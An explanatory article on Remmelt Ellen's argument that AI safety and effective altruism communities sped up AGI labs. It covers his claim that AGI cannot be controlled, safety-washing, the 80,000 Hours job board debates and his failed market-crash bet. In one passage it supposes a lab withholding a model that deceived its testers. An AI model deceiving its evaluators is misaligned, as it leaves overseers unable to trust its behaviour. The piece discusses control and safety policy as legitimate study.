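# Remmelt Ellen's critique of the AI safety and effective altruism communities' ties to AGI labs

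## Who is Remmelt Ellen, and what ties does he object to?

Remmelt Ellen is an organiser and writer in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. He helps run AI Safety Camp, a training programme for newcomers. He also argues that the field has done serious harm by speeding up the technology it meant to make safe, because it supplied OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with researchers, money and a reputation for care. These companies are the main "AGI labs", which aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most people take AGI to mean AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do.

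Ellen criticises a community that he helped to build. He began organising in 2015 for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. On his profile at Manifund, a charitable fundraising website, he writes that he co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands and helped to launch the first AI Safety Camp. In his words, he "never imagined myself to become this critical". He says he first raised his concerns in private. By 2023, after more than a hundred conversations that changed nobody's plans, he had largely given up on persuading insiders. He wrote that people who have built a career on alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what humans want) will not easily change course, which he called understandable.

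He has since left EA but remains on its forum under the username Remmelt. In his profile there, he attributes his departure to "overreaches" he saw in the movement. He says that leading members ran technocratic projects that could go ruinously wrong, that the philosophy put influencing consequences ahead of enabling people to choose together, and that the culture was to press both on outsiders without listening to them closely enough.

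AI Safety Camp began in 2018. Participants join small teams, each of which works online for about three months on a project its leader proposed. The organisers describe this as "learning-by-doing", a way for people to try out a role in AI safety before they commit to one. According to AI Safety Camp, the edition that began in January 2024 had 130 participants in 26 projects, on subjects from the theory of rational agents to copyright lawsuits. Ellen coordinates the Stop/Pause projects, which look for ways to halt or slow AI development, and his colleague Robert Kralisch handles conceptual and technical research. Ellen had about five projects in 2024 and a similar number in 2025, when there were about five times as many other projects each year. He applies his critique to the camp too. He told a prospective donor that some of its alumni had gone on to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and said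 "that would be a reason not to donate to us".

### The communities, the forums and the labs

Ellen writes about two groups. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and forum writers who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a broader movement that also supports causes such as global health, and its members fund much of the safety work. The largest EA-aligned funder of that work is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Many people belong to both groups, but some safety researchers want no association with EA.

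The two groups argue in public on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, an older site devoted to careful reasoning and AI. Ellen posts on both. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes count for more when they come from members whose own writing has scored well. The total is called "karma". High karma means that regular readers were glad to see a post, but it is poor evidence that the post is right, and low karma may only mean that few people opened it. Ellen's highest-scoring LessWrong post between May 2025 and April 2026, at 152 points, was a short item linking to a news story about conservative politicians who oppose AI.

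Still, judging by forum scores, readers received his criticism of the labs better than his theory of AI or his support for blockades. His September 2025 essay on Anthropic's founders scored 79 on the EA Forum and 129 on LessWrong, where it drew 72 comments. His main explainer on why nobody could control AGI scored 4 on the EA Forum. His October 2024 post defending a sit-in at OpenAI's gates had fallen to −19 by the following March and later rose to −13.

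The ties go back to the labs' early years. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, was an early investor in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first, and backers from the same circles invested. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, later became a trustee of Anthropic. 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice organisation, has steered engineers toward jobs at the labs. People from these communities still move to the labs. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, after almost seven years, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude.

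In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Ellen quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and also thought these links mattered. Habryka thought that EA, the LessWrong community and ideas about AI alignment had played a substantial part in the founding of all three labs, with "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". That is, he suspected that powerful AI would be further off without these communities. He also said he was quite uncertain whether a world without the labs would be better.

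Ellen adds that, in his view, the community wasted its leverage over the labs. When the labs were start-ups, he says, they depended on the community for funds, recruits and ideas, so it could have set terms. Instead it chose to collaborate, hoping to get the control problem solved first and to prevent an arms race. He thinks this failed and that the labs no longer need the community's help.

### The premise that nobody can keep AGI safe

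Ellen's critique is backed by a more radical belief, which he takes from his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist. He credits Landry with all the technical reasoning in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023) and describes his own part as translation. Ellen uses familiar words in demanding senses. *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* (2025) defines AGI as a set of connected artificial components that sense and act across many domains and keep operating without needing humans. Such machinery would have to maintain and replace its own parts, which no present system can do. Alignment means, at minimum, controlling those components as they change, well enough to guarantee a high minimum probability that they will not cause human extinction.

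Ellen and Landry argue that controlling a machine means detecting its effects on the world, comparing them with what is acceptable, and correcting them. Sensors and computers can do this for only a small share of the physical effects that a large, self-modifying machine has on its surroundings, and the share shrinks as the machine gains components. Evolutionary selection has no such limit, because any effect that helps a component last or get copied makes that component more common, whether or not the controller notices it. Hardware needs conditions that people could not survive, such as extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals and very little oxygen or water. Over decades or centuries, they argue, the machinery would therefore change the planet towards those conditions, whatever goals its designers gave it, and its controls would miss too much of the change to stop it. They call this "substrate-needs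 convergence". Critics usually reply that control can be reliable without a guarantee. Nobody can prove that a language model will learn grammar, they say, yet developers repeatedly produce models that do, and might get safe behaviour the same way.

Mitchell, a LessWrong commenter, challenged Ellen on this under the 2023 post. He accepted that hardware's needs exert a real pressure but saw no reason why it must outweigh every other pressure. A superintelligent civilisation could build many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. He concluded that Ellen had, at best, an argument that control is impractical, not that it is logically impossible. Ellen answered that redundancy works for things like aircraft software, where conditions are stable and engineers know what to protect, but that learning machinery keeps changing in ways its safeguards weren't designed for. He also said that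 practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI companies.

The doubtful step is from "most effects escape control" to "lethal effects escape control". A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual molecules. If the dangerous changes are large ones, such as a fall in oxygen, a controller may need to watch only for those. Ellen's best answer is that the thermostat's own parts also change. In *Designing for perpetual control* (2025), he compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine, since engineers put in a mechanism at the start and hope it keeps working through endless modification. But conservation of energy, a well-tested law, rules out perpetual motion, and nobody has yet established a comparable law for control.

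Ellen tends to put the burden of proof on his critics, who he writes must first show that evolutionary selection is simple enough for a machine to model. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the related point that nobody has rigorously shown the control problem to be solvable, even in principle. That is a fair complaint about a field that mostly assumes a solution exists, but it doesn't settle whether one does. Ellen himself relayed one reader's view that the crucial claim about evolution was more asserted than proven. He leads a project with the philosopher Anders Sandberg to formalize the argument, for which the camp's Manifund page reports $305,000 in grants.

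### What depends on the premise

Ellen's most sweeping conclusions are that technical alignment research is a dead end wherever people do it, and that nobody should ever build AGI, however carefully they prepare. Both depend on his premise that AGI cannot be controlled, so someone who thinks control is difficult but possible has no reason to accept them.

Most of what he says about the labs doesn't depend on whether AGI can be controlled. He argues that safety techniques help companies sell their products, that managers can reassign safety staff, and that careful-looking research serves as "safety-washing", making a company seem more cautious than it is. He also objects to how EA funders and career advisers have treated the labs, and argues that safety-minded researchers did important capabilities work, which is research or engineering that makes AI more powerful or useful rather than safer.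 These are claims about companies and people, and evidence about them can count for or against the claims. His definition of safety doesn't depend on whether AGI can be controlled either. *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* (2024) defines safety as constraining a system's potential for harm, a standard one can apply to a chatbot today.

The case for slowing down doesn't depend on that premise either. Ellen told the same prospective donor that "it seems good to buy time" even if alignment is solvable. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp with him, thinks alignment is probably possible but has still supported his Stop/Pause projects.

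Ellen's argument that safety researchers cannot catch up with colleagues who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world falls in between, because he does not always say which of two claims he means. He could be making a forecast about underfunded teams in a race, which could be true now and false after a ten-year pause, or repeating Landry's premise that no method could ever contain such systems.

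The premise also changes how much he has to prove. If long-run control is impossible, safety research at a lab brings no lasting benefit, and even a slight acceleration makes it harmful on balance. If control is possible, he must show that the acceleration outweighs the gain in safety, and the answer may differ from one job to the next. He and his critics talk past each other partly because they ask him to weigh the safety gain against the acceleration, while he believes there is no lasting gain.

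### The main posts

- **June 2023:** *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* Safe AGI may be impossible, and the community should investigate that before it spends more on solutions.
- **July 2023:** *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* Ellen asks what came of the community's money.
- **February 2024:** *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs.* He gives four reasons why safety researchers should not work there.
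- **August 2024:** *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI.* Companies use safety researchers to give an impression of safety while they scale up recklessly.
- **October 2024:** *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* and *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions.* Ellen turns to outside pressure: a market crash, non-violent protest, and an end to treating OpenAI as a partner ("defecting" is game theorists' word for breaking off cooperation).
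- **September 2025:** *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists.* Anthropic's founders sped up AI development, first at OpenAI and then as its competitor.
- **October 2025:** *Designing for perpetual control.* The longer AGI has to stay safe, the more the task resembles building a perpetual motion machine.
- **March 2026:** *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?* Ellen sets a puzzle about the labs' main excuse for racing.

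In *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?*, Ellen asks the reader to write a policy for an AI company whose chief executive wants to be one of the "good guys". The company must also lobby its competitors to adopt the policy. Several of Ellen's eight premises favour racing: the bad guys will not pause, and a company that falls behind loses its chance to make the most advanced AI safer. The last two count against it, since rivals learn from whoever leads and catch up sooner, and one unsafe system built by anyone kills everybody.

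Ellen gives no answer, but the puzzle's premises allow few. A company's lead protects nobody if others can catch up and then build the fatal system, and pausing alone does not stop them. If every company tries to stay ahead of the bad guys, they all race, each sure that the others are the bad guys. That leaves some arrangement that binds everyone, and a company convinced by the puzzle would lobby for one. The puzzle is less convincing to a reader who doubts that rivals gain much from the leader's work, or who thinks that a leader could use its safer AI to defend against an unsafe one.

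The post drew little notice, with 8 points on the EA Forum and 24 on LessWrong. In April 2026, Ellen followed it on LessWrong with a link to a *New Yorker* article that questioned whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted. He had posted nothing further on the EA Forum by late September.

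## Does safety research inside an AGI lab do more harm than good?

Ellen opened his February 2024 post by claiming that technical safety researchers do harm "on expectation" when they take jobs at any of the three main AGI labs. He meant harmful on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability, so one researcher who did some good would not disprove the claim. The post is a page of notes giving four reasons, and he developed most of the argument later, in comments to people who disagreed.

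### Safety methods that cannot catch up

Engineers at a lab keep enlarging the models and connecting them to more users, tools and other software, while safety researchers look for general methods for containing whatever the engineers build. A model's computations change with its input, and its output is used in more settings than anyone can list, so the possible failures multiply faster than a safety team can study them. Ellen calls this "interactive complexity" and thinks the team will never catch up at the current pace.

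Ellen thinks the value of safety work depends on the kind of AI. He told the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that it makes a big difference for a small model with a defined use and defined users. He puts AGI at the other extreme, where he thinks control is impossible, and today's general-purpose models somewhere in between. Engineers who make planes or medical devices first settle what the machine is for and who will use it. If lab staff worked on narrowing their models' uses in this way, Ellen wrote, "all power to them!" But he expects their bosses to refuse, because those bosses want to sell a product that anyone can use for anything.

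Cotton-Barratt pointed out that research doesn't do damage merely by failing to make AI safe. Ellen more or less agreed, saying that on his argument from complexity the value of the work "can only asymptotically approach 0". That argument therefore implies at most that safety research is useless, and his claim that it does harm has to rest on his other reasons.

Cotton-Barratt also argued that the methods may not need to work forever, since "hacky" techniques might hold long enough for AI systems to do the crucial safety research themselves. Ellen replied that he hears this all the time from people who have not looked into the limits of control. But Cotton-Barratt himself said that control probably won't scale to arbitrarily powerful systems, and he was proposing only a temporary fix. Ellen values the extra time a pause would provide, but he gives little reason why time gained through imperfect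 safety methods should be worth nothing.

### Safety work that feeds capabilities

Models that ignore instructions or break in ways nobody can diagnose are hard to sell, so techniques for inspecting models and making them follow instructions also help engineers turn them into products. Ellen adds that safety research can also create infohazards, true information that does harm by spreading. For example, a safety researcher studies what a model might become capable of and tells colleagues, one of whom then builds that capability.

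A commenter on LessWrong questioned whether research works like that. Several people are usually close to making the same discovery, the commenter argued, so a few safety-minded researchers would hardly change what the labs can do. Ellen replied that a clever specialist in dangerous capabilities might well think of mechanisms others had missed. That is possible, but he gave no example, and the commenter's account better fits a field with many researchers.

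The worry about products is harder to dismiss, because the lab only has to use the work, and nobody needs to have a unique idea. Ellen's critics usually respond with an argument about scale. A commenter on his later essay about Anthropic compared more than $600 billion a year of AI spending, a figure taken from Ellen, with less than $0.2 billion for AI safety. The commenter argued that doubling the safety effort is feasible but nobody could noticeably affect capabilities, so alignment researchers should "sleep peacefully at night". The ratio of about 3,000 to one makes it unlikely that a typical safety project speeds up AI much. It is weaker evidence about exceptional projects, because most of the $600 billion goes on running and expanding what already works, and one technique that makes models much easier to sell could attract far more money than it cost.

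Another commenter on the same essay accepted that Anthropic's leaders had sped up AI, but thought an ordinary new hire would barely affect timelines and might affect the risk much more. Ellen rejects the claim about risk, for the reasons about complexity given earlier.

### Pressure on the researchers

Ellen's third reason is that competition changes what safety staff do and think. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research that Google could sell, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft and released ChatGPT, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. When a company becomes more commercial, its managers can reassign safety researchers, who must accept the new work or leave. A subtler effect, he thinks, is that people who work long hours among colleagues on the same kind of pay gradually lose their sense of what is safe.

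His evidence for this was thin. In a footnote he passed on a rumour, which he said he could not confirm, that Google managers were making DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their hours getting Gemini, Google's AI model, ready for launch. Asked how he had heard it, he said that one person had told him, after hearing it from another person who was connected to people at DeepMind. That hearsay is too indirect to support an argument. His other example was a lab researcher who offered to read his outline of the control problem and never got back to him, but people outside AI labs also fail to answer long documents.

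Several people replied that safety researchers also influence their colleagues at the labs. Derek Shiller, on the EA Forum, guessed that capabilities researchers would take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. A LessWrong commenter argued that members of an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs, so if one of them keeps arguing persuasively that AI could kill everyone, their colleagues will come to believe it more. This commenter even recommended taking capabilities jobs, because colleagues would find it harder to dismiss an engineer on their own team who is frightened by the work than a safety researcher.

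Ellen answered that a company is more than a group of people who talk to each other. It hires and fires, the most power-hungry tend to rise, and staff can believe that their employer adds to the risk of extinction "yet still go with the flow". He listed common reasons for this, such as deference to authority and the comfort of seeing everyone else carry on. Both accounts are plausible, but neither side offered measurements. It probably matters a lot whether worried employees have any say over decisions such as whether to release a model.

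Shiller's other arguments do not require insiders to persuade anybody. Staff can monitor what the lab is doing and use the experience later. Their written objections create a record that could matter after a disaster or in a dispute. Staff are also already in place if the company's internal politics change. Ellen replied that everyone had seen which way the politics change under competition, and that researchers could "wait that out as much as they like".

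### Looking safe

The argument about safety-washing is the most important part of Ellen's case because it explains how useless safety research can do harm. Ellen separates actual safety, which depends on what a system does to people and their surroundings, from perceived safety, which depends mostly on what people hear about it. A lab needs investors, recruits, customers and tolerant regulators, all of whom are more willing to support a lab that looks careful. He notes that DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019 and could not have continued without Google's money. If safety research adds almost nothing to actual safety but a good deal to perceived safety, its main effect is that outsiders let the lab continue instead of restricting scaling, the only measure he thinks would work.

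Cotton-Barratt summarized this argument, and Ellen called it a great summary. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the conclusion follows from the premise but doubted the premise. He said some safety work makes a lab look worse, because a team that monitors dangerous capabilities might alarm outsiders in good time. Ellen thought such a team was also "great marketing", since it suggests to clients that the product is powerful enough to need watching. Cotton-Barratt also doubted that investors and regulators can tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, weakening the team would barely change how safe the lab looks. Ellen called this a fair argument and said he would think about it.

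I found no later answer from him in the thread, and the point is serious. If outsiders notice only that a safety team exists, a good researcher who joins it improves actual safety somewhat while adding almost nothing to the safety-washing.

A LessWrong commenter reached a similar conclusion, arguing that if you turn the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the safety-washing will happen anyway, "just marginally less effectively".

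Ellen replied that the question should be what the community does, not what one person decides. If EA organisations all stopped recommending these jobs and said why, a whole community would notice that the labs had broken their side of the bargain, and might start to restrict them. He would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" join. This is a better argument than the one in his post, but it addresses whether a movement should endorse the job rather than whether a given researcher does harm by joining, so someone could accept it and still take the job quietly.

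Shiller asked whether it would be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety. Ellen said it depended on the work. He would welcome a budget for narrowing what the models are for. If a safety role is nearly ceremonial, he would prefer that the labs not hire for it and openly admit that they are "recklessly scaling ahead".

### Interpretability and "tractability-washing"

One of the slogans Ellen mocked in 2024 was "look, pretty visualisations of what's going on inside AI". He was targeting interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model as it computes. He later accused this research of "tractability-washing", or making the safety problem look more solvable than it is. Tractability-washing differs from ordinary safety-washing in that the researchers may be sincere and may mislead themselves as well as others.

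Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, has also had suspicions. He made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into more readable pieces. In *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*, he praised the experiments but said the paper had fallen short of his expectations. He was starting to worry that safety-washing explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, took the opposite view of the field, saying that its successes were multiplying fast even as outsiders kept dismissing it.

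Since then the researchers have scaled down some of their ambitions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how his team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to problems where it could test whether its methods helped. In *Would This Change Your Answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to see what causes it. They asked AI agents to predict the results of such edits, and agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

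This supports Ellen's view that the problem is hard. But it counts against the idea that the research exists mainly to reassure people, because Anthropic's own researchers helped publish the discouraging result and Nanda publicly explained his team's change of course. Still, a retreat from seeking full understanding to more modest goals is roughly what Ellen would have predicted, and customers who saw the earlier diagrams may never hear about it.

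### A worked example

An inequality shows where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the chance that safety work inside a lab can succeed at all, *b* the amount by which one researcher's work would reduce the risk of catastrophe if it can, and *c* the amount the same researcher adds to that risk through acceleration and safety-washing. Joining a lab helps if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*.

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the post would otherwise stay empty, *b* is 10 chances in a million and *c* is 1 in a million. Joining then breaks even at *p* = 10%. If a less worried candidate would otherwise take the job, the researcher is responsible only for the difference between the two of them. Both figures then shrink, say to 2 and 0.1 in a million, and the break-even point falls to 5%.

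| Chance that in-lab safety work can succeed (*p*) | Net effect if the post stays empty otherwise | Net effect if a less worried hire takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 in a million safer | 0.5 in a million safer |
| 10% | no difference | 0.1 in a million safer |
| 1% | 0.9 in a million worse | 0.08 in a million worse |
| 0% | 1 in a million worse | 0.1 in a million worse |

Ellen puts *p* near zero (the bottom row), while his critics mostly put it, implicitly, well above the break-even point. If someone else would otherwise take the job, joining the lab makes less difference to both the harm and the benefit. This favours joining only if it shrinks the harm more than the benefit. It favours staying away if the replacement would do the safety work nearly as well but do less to make the lab look good.

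The inequality also leaves out whistleblowing, which Ellen accepts as a possible benefit. When Shiller said that employees can blow the whistle and outsiders cannot, Ellen answered, "This is the crux for me." If some did so, he had "some hope left" that having safety researchers at the labs would turn out well. If the same imaginary researcher had a 5% chance of one day disclosing something that removes 40 in a million of risk, that would add 2 in a million to the expected benefit, enough to make joining worthwhile in the first column even if *p* is zero. So even if AGI is uncontrollable, the answer also depends on how likely insiders are to act against their employer.

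### What would count as resistance from insiders

In early 2024, Ellen knew of no lab researcher who had decided to blow the whistle. He asked when safety staff would resist dangerous scaling ("If not now, when?") and said he was hoping to change his mind. He said he would be impressed if safety researchers at the labs joined forces to restrict harmful scaling.

If hundreds of lab employees signed an open letter asking governments to slow AI development, that would come close to what he hoped for, and the letter would carry weight because the signatories worked at the labs. But employees can sign a letter and continue their work. A long list of signatures also wouldn't show that safety staff had persuaded their colleagues, since engineers might have signed because they were alarmed by what they were building.

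Or suppose a lab withheld a finished model because the model had deceived its testers. In-house safety work would then have stopped a product at some cost to the company, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that such work is ceremonial.

If a lab withheld a deceptive model, Ellen could reply that it had only caught a local fault. On his account, a lab that visibly holds back a bad model also earns more trust to build the next one. He may be right about that. But if releasing a deceptive model shows that safety teams are powerless, and withholding one shows that they are good publicity, no release decision could be evidence against his view. Joint action by lab staff is a fairer test because he said beforehand that it would count.

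### Pressure from outside

Ellen wants insiders to disclose ordinary wrongdoing now rather than wait for signs of extinction risk. His examples include copyrighted or illegal material in training data, mistreatment of data workers, and products released for uses nobody tested. Publishers and regulators could take such evidence to court. A LessWrong commenter objected that there was nothing to reveal, since everyone knows the labs are pursuing AGI, and that pressing the accelerator far from a cliff differs from pressing it at the edge. Ellen replied that by the time the edge is visible, the companies will be too rich and powerful to stop.

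By October 2024 Ellen had given up on persuasion from within, at least at OpenAI. *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions* argues that the company recruited researchers on a promise of safe AGI, then pushed out the safety researchers and pursued profit, and that people will come to accept this as normal if nobody reacts. He suggested lawsuits, complaints to regulators, public demonstrations of models malfunctioning, and donations to groups that represent the people affected. He warned against smear campaigns, partly because OpenAI could outspend its critics. One commenter, who thought OpenAI did more good than harm leaving aside future risks, asked him to justify his claim that harms were increasing. Ellen replied that growth requires more data, more automated work, more uses and more hardware, and that each brings its own harms, but he said he was not claiming that the harms outweighed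 the benefits.

Ellen also helped to organise Stop AI, a group that planned to block the entrance to OpenAI's office with a sit-in on October 21, 2024. Its members expected repeated arrests and meant to argue in court that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Ellen insisted on non-violence and thought a small blockade could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side", but that stopping AI would take many more communities. In his post defending the plan, which fell to a score of −19, he criticised how his colleague's press release had combined two expert surveys and said that AGI within a year made no sense to him. But he stood by the press release's claim that AGI would carry a risk of extinction above 99%. A commenter warned that readers would see only that figure, find that even most worried experts reject it, and dismiss the group. Ellen broadly agreed with the criticism of the press release.

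### Was OpenAI close to a cliff?

The strategy relies partly on OpenAI's weak finances. In *OpenAI defected*, Ellen noted that the company expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 and needed new cash from investors every ten months or less. He wrote that it was "constantly nearing a financial cliff" and would fail if concerned communities seriously worked together against it. Its failure could set off an industry-wide crash, which campaigners could use to get laws passed. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), he had put the chance of a lasting crash within five years at 80% or more, and suggested that after a crash governments require independent auditors to vet AI models before sale.

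He put money on a version of this. Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, would pay $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026, and that Ellen would pay $5,000 if it did not. A crash meant that at least two of these things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 came in below $1.6 billion.
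- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 came in below $400 million.
- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, earned less than $8.5 billion from data centres in any one quarter.

At those odds, Ellen breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is about 17%. He first estimated the chance at about 25%, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500, while Abramovitch estimated it at about 4%. Within two weeks, Ellen cut his estimate to 12.5% because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. That gave him an expected loss of $1,250, but he said he would still stick to the bet.

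Ellen has effectively lost his bet with Abramovitch that the AI market would crash, though the bet's term has not ended. Early in 2026, Lee Bousfield pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the revenue thresholds for both years, so Ellen would lose even if a solar storm knocked out all electronics. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 was $13.1 billion, eight times the threshold. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Abramovitch agreed, said he had asked for payment and offered a similar bet again.

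The result reflects the terms more than it tests Ellen's theory. He had expected investors to pull out while most customers kept paying, but the criteria measured customers, as a forum member, Emre Kaplan, noticed at once. Ellen explained that he had proposed measures of investment, but that Abramovitch thought interest rates or tariffs could distort them, so they had compromised.

By May 2025 Ellen had moved away from the image of a cliff. He still thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money on what they sold, and that cheaper rivals would push their prices down. But he wrote under the announcement of the bet that, unless investment dried up soon, they could continue for some years and eventually find ways to lock customers in. Sales kept growing. Bousfield cited reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion at the end of 2025 and $25 billion in February 2026. OpenAI may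 still be losing money, but revenue on that scale makes it look much harder for campaigners to topple than Ellen suggested in 2024. For Ellen's forecast to come true, investment and share prices must both fall sharply and stay down for at least three months. The forecast runs until August 2029, and he lowered its probability to 40% at one point and later raised it to 70%.

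## Do EA career advice and money feed the labs?

In May 2023, nine months before Ellen published his four reasons against safety jobs at the labs, he emailed staff at 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic openings on its job board. 80,000 Hours listed these jobs under AI safety and described them as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. Several had no obvious connection with safety. OpenAI was hiring an engineer to support its staff's Macs and local network, and Anthropic was hiring a product manager to prototype products and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to test and record techniques useful to customers.

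Ellen asked 80,000 Hours to warn applicants about how the companies had behaved, since he suspected that at least half of the visitors to its job board didn't know. The organisation removed one job he had flagged, for a software engineer on a human data team, because it now looked more like capabilities work than it had in the original advertisement. In February 2024, Ellen wrote in the comments on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that otherwise "little has changed".

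Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". He had explained why in a 2023 article, writing that people at fast-growing, high-performing organisations learn quickly and leave with a respected name on their CV and useful contacts, which 80,000 Hours calls "career capital". He also urged "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

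Ellen thought the job board undercut the article. He argued that if the right choice varies from person to person, readers need to see the cautions before they apply, but the button on each listing took them straight to the job page. He suggested putting a link to the article's advice on reducing the downsides just above the button. He also criticized the article's suggestion that moving faster might keep less cautious projects out of the field, because staff at all three labs could use it to justify racing one another.

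Another commenter asked Hilton about a "halo effect", in which a lab looks better because 80,000 Hours, which is known for wanting to do good, recommends working there. The commenter also asked whether getting safety-minded people inside would justify that effect. This is directly relevant to Ellen's call for the community to withdraw its endorsement together, which he compared to a protest that works better when several people show up. On this view, a career adviser bears more responsibility than an applicant because its recommendation reaches thousands of people and shows them what the community thinks of the lab.

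### The call to drop OpenAI

The dispute grew much larger in July 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded its team working on controlling superhuman AI and the public had learned that it made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that OpenAI had been so reckless and manipulative that it no longer deserved free recruits. The post scored 266 on the EA Forum, more than three times the score of Ellen's later essay on Anthropic. Raemon accepted that a few people with a clear plan and a good understanding of the company might do useful work there, but thought a public job board was a poor way to find them.

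Conor Barnes, who ran the board, said he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise preventing catastrophe, but he did not regard a listing as an endorsement. Since the news about OpenAI a month earlier, the only OpenAI jobs the board had listed were in information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company should keep its models from being stolen, and that talented people could still do important safety research there even if they had little political power.

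Raemon asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI labelled ordinary product work "alignment", and estimated a 60% chance that one listed alignment job was mostly capabilities work. Barnes replied that he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less about safety. Those are usable tests, though a lab could pass both even if its safety team had no effect on what the lab released.

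Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would take a listing as an endorsement regardless of the small print. He proposed a separate section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse. He said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10% of the job board's readers saw a listing as a partial endorsement. Oliver Habryka wanted 80,000 Hours to act like a rating agency and publish its ratings even when they were harsh. His draft warning compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does.

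Barnes rewrote the disclaimer within two days. Linda Linsefors, Ellen's co-organiser, looked for it later that month and couldn't find it. On LessWrong she had said she was considering telling people not to trust 80,000 Hours' advice until its job board carried warnings.

A commenter called Elizabeth asked who would do good safety work at OpenAI but needed a job board to tell them that OpenAI, the best-known AI company in the world, was hiring. She meant that the listings did little good, but her argument also limits the harm they could do through recruitment. If capable applicants already know about the labs, the board probably supplies few engineers that the labs would otherwise lack. The halo effect is then the more serious charge, though nobody in the debate had measured it.

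By March 2026 the board's warning was far blunter than anything Ellen had asked for in 2023. 80,000 Hours told readers that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our future" by speeding toward AI that improves itself. It recommended only safety and security roles at Anthropic, and only to people who had a confident case for the job's safety impact, had compared the job with their other options and had discussed it with someone else, such as an adviser.

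Ellen took his position early, and 80,000 Hours later came close to it on non-safety jobs and warnings. OpenAI's conduct seems to have influenced that change more than Ellen's emails did, since Barnes cited it when he cut the listings. Ellen and 80,000 Hours still disagree about safety jobs. Ellen also overlooked part of the change. His September 2025 essay said that 80,000 Hours still recommended talented engineers to Anthropic. He added a correction after Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, pointed out that the linked jobs were at least vaguely related to safety, though Shlegeris thought some of them could help only by making Anthropic more powerful.

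Other parts of EA still advertise jobs at the labs. In mid-2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board advertised a $325,000 job forecasting catastrophic risks at OpenAI (*Threat Modeler, Preparedness*). It also advertised an Anthropic job paying up to $485,000 (*Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*). That listing gave "building career capital" as one route to impact, as Hilton had argued in 2023. Both jobs have a plausible link to safety, and at those salaries the companies could probably fill them without EA's help.

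### The early money

When Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, Holden Karnofsky, then its head, joined OpenAI's board. At the time, Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher, and Amodei's sister Daniela, whom Karnofsky married. Both Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Ellen says the grant kept OpenAI running after Elon Musk, its biggest backer, left, and made the company respectable to safety researchers who had doubted it. The second claim is easier to believe than the first. Microsoft later invested $1 billion, more than thirty times as much, although the grant came when OpenAI was a nonprofit with far fewer sources of money.

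Anthropic's first investors in 2021 included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. About a year later FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in fraud later in 2022. Ellen's essay at first conflated these investments, and Tallinn corrected him in the comments.

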